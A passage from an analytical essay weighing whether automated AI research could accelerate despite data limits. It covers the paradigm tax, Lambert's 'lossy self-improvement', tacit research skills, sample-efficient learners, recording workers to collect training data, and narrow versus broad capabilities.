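Davidson expects a constant handicap because human data is equally unavailable at every step above the ceiling. This is a good reason to think the loss of human help won't get worse, but it doesn't show that making better data stays equally hard. A more capable AI is better at making data, but its successor also needs better data. The handicap grows if that need rises faster than the AI's ability to meet it.

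The false-pass rate that a developer needs from a grader, for example, can stay the same from one generation of models to the next, which supports Davidson's view. But reaching that rate may take more work each time if stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

Part of the paradigm tax might also be a fixed amount of time rather than a percentage. If learning each new paradigm takes three months of experiments on the company's chips, every step takes at least three months, however fast the rest of the research becomes. Acceleration continues only if this learning time keeps falling too. Better learning methods could shorten it, so continued acceleration depends heavily on whether the tax disappears, as Davidson suggests.

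Even a slowdown that ended early could add a lot of time, because the early steps are the longest. If just the first two steps took 50% longer, the total would be 33 months, compared with 36 if every step did.

If data work falls further behind expectations with each step, the problem could be hard to notice at first. Suppose four steps are expected to take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, with half of each spent on algorithms and half on data. If the data work takes 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as long as expected, the steps take 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months. Progress seems to be accelerating, but if the pattern continues, no step will ever take less than a year, because the data work alone takes 12 months each time.

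Davidson also considers a model in which the ceiling makes acceleration stronger. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, this difficulty has already been slowing progress by more each year. Once data is above the ceiling, the difficulty stops growing, and progress accelerates more than past progress would suggest. He thinks an abrupt change is more likely than a gradual one, since constructing data from scratch is a different kind of work from extracting it.

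He points out that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and that software progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest a small effect. This evidence is reassuring under the model in which the difficulty builds up gradually. But if the difficulty arrives abruptly at the ceiling, as he thinks more likely, steady progress just below the ceiling is weak evidence of what happens above it.

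### Fields where AI has passed human level

AlphaZero passed human level without plateauing there, but it never learned from human data. Its success therefore doesn't show how much progress slows when a system that has learned from human data must continue without it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of how much a model can speed up AI training code. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold over successive Claude models, while a skilled person reaches about 4-fold. Though the models had learned from a great deal of human code, their results passed human level without an obvious slowdown. But a computer can measure exactly how fast a program runs, which makes this one of the easiest parts of AI research to grade.

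Because of these results, part of a 2025 argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is now out of date. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he described AI as getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at narrow ones.

Evidence from mathematics is harder to interpret because so far it fits two different views. In the August 2026 *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that AI has made real breakthroughs on specific problems, such as finding counterexamples to conjectures. But he has not seen it produce an impressive new theory like group theory, and he worries that new ways of thinking are harder to train because they take so long to prove useful. Greenblatt replies that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI has begun to find smaller new constructions and connections. He sees these as points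 on a continuum that AI is still moving along.

Fields where work is easy to check don't necessarily progress equally fast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering ones, although programs can grade much of the work in both fields.

Greenblatt and Lambert disagree about how much models have improved at work that is hard to check. Lambert thinks models' writing has levelled off at about the limit of human taste. Greenblatt sees large improvements since GPT-4 even in the hardest fields to check, though he accepts that models may still do parts of a job much worse than a typical professional. Neither view is much evidence about progress beyond the best humans, because models in these fields have mostly not reached that level.

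AI research includes both kinds of work. Greenblatt expects it to suit AI training even better than mathematics in some ways. A researcher trying to halve a model's training time can measure her progress, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close she is to a proof. The benefits of new machine learning methods also tend to add up. He thinks the choice of very large experiments is the hardest part to check, because a company can run only a few. Companies could train smaller models to run more rounds, but their final models would be less capable.

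### Learning methods that nobody has written about

Evidence on the paradigm tax is mostly indirect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He argues that the gap persists even after a model's general training, since an experienced programmer can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a model still needs large amounts of expert data.

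Making models bigger would not solve the problem. Patel's calculation uses a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

error = constant + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

When a developer divides compute optimally between model size (*N*) and data (*D*), the model-size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. This saving is far smaller than the gap in data efficiency between models and people.

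Better training methods can also reduce the need for data. *March 2026 News* (2026), a Gwern.net newsletter, reports on NanoGPT Slowrun, a competition to train language models with limited data and unlimited compute. Entrants had made training 5.5 times as data-efficient, partly by training on the same text repeatedly, using stronger safeguards against memorisation, and combining several models. Closing a 100,000-fold to million-fold gap would take seven or eight gains of that size. Some of these methods also save data by using more compute, a poor trade-off for a company whose stock of chips barely grows.

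However, models don't always have to be retrained to learn something new. Greenblatt estimates that within an hour, a leading model can understand an unfamiliar code base about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Models from 2024 and early 2025 perhaps understood as much as a person does after one day. These are informal impressions, but they suggest that models are getting better at using material outside their training data, which would reduce the tax.

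A few weeks' worth of understanding could be enough to use a new training method every day but not to invent one or see how to improve it. A reader of the Forethought newsletter makes a related objection to Davidson, arguing that good research judgement has to keep up as the field advances, and that a researcher who needs masses of data to update that judgement will fall behind. The reader therefore thinks there is a good chance that a meaningful intelligence explosion is difficult or impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do.

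Davidson's article contains a partial answer to the reader's objection. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce for a while, even after AI could match them overall. Without people, AI would have to rely on constant checking and very long thinking for those parts. He acknowledges that this would be "a major drag" but expects AI's other advantages to make up for it. The checking and thinking would still use compute that could otherwise go to experiments, so the objection is strongest if compute is also scarce.

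### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert makes a broader case against a fast takeoff. The idea of recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: AI can keep producing better AI, each generation makes bigger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction to undermine all three. He predicts progress that looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In the example above, progress is linear if the handicap doubles each time, because every step then takes as long as the last.

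One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. A model that improves on its practice tasks may not get much better at designing its successor. Lambert remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that automatically searches for good model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

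Another is that extra agents help less and less. Lambert uses Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If *n* agents can share a fraction *p* of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 95% of the work can be split among agents, 30 agents finish it about 12 times as fast as one, and 300 agents about 19 times as fast, but no number of agents can be more than 20 times as fast. Lambert also says that copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. This applies to data too, since a thousand copies of a model may write a thousand versions of the same practice task.

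He also expects people to keep deciding who gets compute, though he thinks this will slow progress less.

As in the earlier formula for data, the limit rises as AI does more of the work that sets it, from 20 to 40 if AI halves the sequential part. A commenter on Interconnects asks whether the friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck, and Lambert's essay doesn't answer this. Lambert also cites Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. But estimates of the return on research already include past increases in difficulty, so the brake would change the forecast only if difficulty rose faster than before.

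Lambert's strongest point against Davidson may be his doubt that automated research will produce new paradigms at all. He expects AI to be very good at refining existing methods but worries that this won't lead to new kinds of AI. Reed similarly told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at coming up with new paradigms. If they are right, AI would largely avoid the paradigm tax, but only because it had stopped making the advances that incur it. Davidson replies that companies could search for new approaches on a massive scale, and that human brains prove that much more efficient learning is possible. However, the example of the brain doesn't show how long the search would take.

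Commenters on Lambert's essay also disagree about whether AI can make the data it needs. One expects models to create nearly unlimited useful data in mathematics, then in programming and probably physics. Another says models are "quite awful" at devising data but good at getting the most out of existing data. If the second commenter is right, AI is still best at the kind of improvement that can't raise data above the quality humans can supply.

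Greenblatt suggests an experiment to measure how much AI still depends on experts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 would build one set of post-training data using the best current methods, internet data and very little expert help. It would build another using 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. He expects the first set to do quite well, but notes that Mythos may not be able to produce a model more capable than itself. To test Davidson's premise, researchers would have to start with the strongest model available, train it on data it had made, and repeat this with each improved model. They could then compare how much compute was needed for each gain of the same size.

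## Skills for which little data exists

Developers can improve only the data they have, and for many skills they have almost none. This lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. It could also keep an AI system that excels at research from learning to do the work in the rest of the economy.

### What researchers know but don't write down

Tom Reed argues that AI systems can't set off an intelligence explosion until they master AI research, and that they lack the data to do so. As Transformer presents his case, the work requires research taste as well as skill at designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running clusters of chips the size of small cities. People learn these skills on the job, and much of what they know exists only in their heads.

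A published paper describes the method that worked, but it rarely lists the methods the team gave up on or explains why someone suspected a bug rather than a bad idea. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes taste as part of a cycle in which researchers use their judgement to seek out informative observations, which then improve their judgement. Training a model only on finished papers gives it little data about this process.

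Davidson concedes in his Forethought article that practice through RL still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. If that continues, a company may have to make data for most parts of the research process, by recording researchers' screens or building environments for every kind of task.

Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week building each of its environments to fix one observed failure, according to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). At that rate, 200 engineers could cover 10,000 research skills in about a year, which a large company could afford. But this only works for failures that someone can notice and turn into an exercise. A poor choice of research direction is much harder to turn into an exercise.

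### AI companies as their own source of data

Davidson replies that AI companies can observe their own research and build exercises around their models' failures. The companies' researchers can help.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt suggests that an AI company could turn a model's successful experiment with a new training method into an environment for later models. It could also plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward a model for finding it, or have models practise research on a small scale, such as making a tiny language model learn faster on eight chips. He expects these skills to transfer to real research fairly well, but not amazingly.

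Greenblatt thinks AI systems already match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he adds that mediocre research isn't very useful. METR (2026) cites a survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. Both claims are opinions, and entry-level researchers have the least of the experience that Reed considers hard to replace.

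How much a company can learn by observing itself depends on the skill. If 1,000 researchers each run ten small experiments a week, they produce about 500,000 examples a year. But if the company makes five very large training runs a year, it gets five examples of deciding what should go into one. In the earlier business example, it took about 200 decisions to tell a good decision-maker from a poor one, and collecting that many at this rate would take 40 years. The company could leave these few decisions to people, at least until faster progress made them much more frequent.

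Some of the skills on Reed's list also matter less here. Transformer includes chip production, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't depend on making more chips. In his own essay, Reed treats coding as an exception to the lack of data, because a code repository is a record of the work itself. The essay is mainly about what happens after AI research has been automated.

### Finding a more efficient learner

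Today's models would need a huge number of examples to learn every job. Davidson expects AI companies to avoid this by first using automated researchers to find an algorithm that learns skills from far less data than today's models need. He argues that this algorithm will work on real jobs even if AI systems developed it on digital tasks, so a modest amount of real-world data will be enough.

He sees several ways to find such a learner. One is a better method of training models from scratch, although he is unsure whether this alone would match people. Another is in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its context without changing its weights. He thinks this would require the model to take notes in "neuralese", an internal form richer than words. A model could also write many practice examples from a small real sample, which would reduce the real-world data it needs even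 if it trains on just as much data in total.

Human brains show that efficient learning is possible. A common objection is that evolution already trained the brain on billions of years of data. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way to learn, but the genome is too small to hold that many learned weights. Although Patel doubts that human-level AI is close, his answer supports Davidson on this point.

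It is less clear that researchers are getting nearer to such a learner. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He notes that people can learn to control a robot arm remotely within hours, while AI systems given millions of hours of demonstrations have not learned to do complex, open-ended tasks with one. Reed adds that if better data explains most past efficiency gains, as Epoch AI thinks it might, new algorithms have a weak record, especially when compute stays constant. Davidson is therefore relying on automated researchers to succeed where people may have made little progress.

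### Does a learning algorithm carry over?

Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to play either game. Researchers developed the Transformer network design for text, and it later worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved to help people hunt on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

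The Transformer example is not enough to support Davidson's argument, because Transformers usually train on a lot of data from each new field. Their success doesn't show that an algorithm that learns efficiently in one field will also do so in another. Human learning is better evidence, because people can learn very different skills from relatively few examples. But people designed modern jobs, tools and courses to suit human learners. An algorithm that AI systems chose for its results on coding and mathematics might not suit them as well.

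In-context learning raises another difficulty, because the learning algorithm would itself be part of what the network learned in training, and Davidson agrees that trained networks generalise poorly. He acknowledges that in-context learning is an in-between case.

His better argument is that companies can test whether an algorithm transfers, whereas evolution never selected human learning for uses beyond survival. A company could develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, an old government computer system and a few real jobs. The company would keep revising the algorithm until it did well on all of them.

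Reed doubts that this would be enough, because a company needs a varied set of real problems to judge a learning algorithm, and scores on artificial ones can mislead. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A company that revises the algorithm until it passes a set of tests may also end up with one suited to those tests in particular. Patel adds that some of the most important tasks, such as running a business or negotiating a trade deal, are too long and depend too much on other people to reproduce in an environment.

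Greenblatt replies that training doesn't have to look like the real job. He suspects that most of Mythos 5's training environments are very different from the tasks people give it, and that transfer and a little realistic data make up the difference. He would train models in many environments where they have to work out unfamiliar rules, learn quickly from feedback and live with the consequences of their mistakes. Such a model could start work at the chipmaker TSMC without knowing much about its factories and learn on the job, as a new engineer would.

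A company could test this by watching the model do a real job for a few days. That would show whether the model learns quickly, but not whether its decisions turn out well a year later.

### A thousand workers for four months

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in that job within four months. A thousand people working for four months do 4,000 months of work, or about 333 years. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 690,000 hours.

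Recording the roughly 800 occupations that Foody counts in the United States would take 800,000 people. If each person agreed to be recorded for $10,000, the total cost would be $8 billion, less than half of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2026.

Whether this is enough data depends on how efficiently the AI system learns. If a person needs three years to become good at a job, 333 years of recordings is about 110 times as much, so an AI system could need 100 times as much data as a person and still learn the job. But if it needed 100,000 times as much, which is the low end of Davidson's estimate for today's models, the recordings would be equivalent to only about seven hours of human experience. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because Davidson's estimate includes learning language and everything else from scratch, but the plan still depends heavily on first finding a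 more sample-efficient learner.

Reed objects that for most jobs there is nothing to learn from, so better sample efficiency doesn't help. The internet has plenty of advice on how to raise money for a company, but no step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Davidson's recordings would supply the missing data, so this part of the dispute is about how long it would take to collect and use them. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, collecting enough data would take months. He expects the first attempt to fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. These delays could add up to several years. Transformer also reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured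 for current training methods. Davidson assumes an AI that can learn from messy data as well as people do, which would remove much of this difficulty.

Some jobs also depend on knowledge that only one person has. Davidson expects AI to learn these jobs more slowly, by following that person like an apprentice.

### Rare events and slow results

Recording 1,000 people for four months produces about 333 years of recorded work, but no one is recorded for longer than four months. If each worker faces a certain emergency once every ten years on average, the recordings should contain about 33 examples. If it happens once every 1,000 years of work, there is a 72% chance that the recordings contain none.

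Events that affect everyone at once are harder to record. Suppose a banking crisis begins about once every ten years. The chance that one begins in any given four months is only about 3%. If none does, recording a million bankers instead of a thousand would not help. Old documents and simulations could fill part of this gap, though they rarely show what people did hour by hour.

The recordings would also stop before many results were known. An engineer's design choice may not cause problems until five years later. A company could record projects at every stage, but it would still have to connect each early decision to its eventual result, perhaps from old files, which don't exist for new questions. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test, and reports that both sides mostly accept delays of this kind.

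Some information doesn't exist until people act. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that customers reveal what they want through what they buy, so a simulation can't show whether a new product will sell unless the simulation's designer already knows their preferences. He also credits Herbie Bradley with the point that the tasks in an economy may change as AI takes over some of them, which would make recordings out of date.

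These limits apply to people too. Most bankers have lived through few crises, and most managers never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. An AI system could therefore match people in many jobs without this data. The lack of data would be a greater obstacle to performing much better than people do.

### Companies that guard their data

Many companies have useful records of their work but won't share them. If a manufacturer's data helps train a model that competitors can also use, the manufacturer may lose its advantage. AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

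Davidson thinks AI companies will eventually be able to offer more for the data than its owners could earn by keeping it. But a deal that would benefit everyone can still fail. In a footnote to his Forethought article, he imagines a sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company, now the scarce supplier, takes $4 of that, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them instead of the $2 they made before. Each company would therefore like to be the one that holds out, and no two want to sell without the third. Davidson is unsure how realistic this is.

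He expects exclusive deals to work better. The AI company would train a model on one customer's data and let only that customer use it. But this leaves much less data for each job. A company with 20 people in a role would produce less than seven years of experience in four months, compared with 333 years from 1,000 people. The model would have to be about 50 times as efficient to learn as much.

Privacy law and other rules may cause further delays, especially in heavily regulated industries. Davidson doesn't consider this a strong barrier, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers, and an AI company could train the model on the customer's own computers. Employees might also resist recording their work if the recordings would help to replace them. He still guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence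 explosion, because once one company adopts it, its rivals will find it hard not to do the same.

Reed thinks owners of data have far more power than they realise. AI companies could collect the data themselves by setting up their own businesses, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras. But this would be expensive, and AI could then improve no faster than those businesses could collect data.

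### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could therefore accelerate while a lack of data still limits AI's use in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only gains in narrow capabilities speed up further research.

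The earlier condition for acceleration was *s* + *p* × *q* > 1. It still applies to algorithms if *p* and *q* refer to narrow capability alone. For broad capability to accelerate as well,

*s* + *p* × *q* + *v* > 1

where *v* is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability to algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1%. If each new gain in algorithms does less for broad capability than the one before, *v* is negative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data outside AI research could cause this, but they don't model it.

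A simple example, with arbitrary numbers, shows how it could happen. Let narrow capability equal algorithmic efficiency, and let

broad capability = 1 / (0.5/algorithmic efficiency + 0.5/real-world data)

| Algorithmic efficiency | Narrow capability | Broad capability if real-world data stays at 1 | Broad capability if real-world data is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 10 |
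| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 18 |

With the earlier values (*s* = 0.3, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 1), the condition for algorithms gives 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. With real-world data fixed at 1, *v* starts at −0.5 and the condition for broad capability gives only 0.6, so its growth slows. Once algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, algorithms are improving about 26% faster than at the start, but broad capability is growing at less than a quarter of its initial rate.

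The shortage also makes data more valuable. Ten times as much real-world data raises broad capability by a factor of 1.8 when algorithmic efficiency is 1, and by a factor of about 9 when efficiency is 100. At the higher efficiency, AI companies would have much more reason to pay for data, as Davidson expects, and broad capability could rise quickly once they had it.

Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. An acceleration might cover mathematics and much of programming as well as AI research, because all three are relatively easy to check. It could later spread to other work.

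Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world without mastering politics or business, if it became good enough at designing chips, building factories and operating robots. But these skills also depend on real-world data, and running a chip factory is one of Reed's main examples of work that nobody has recorded in a usable form. An AI company can observe its own researchers, but to learn how TSMC makes chips it would need TSMC's cooperation or a factory of its own.
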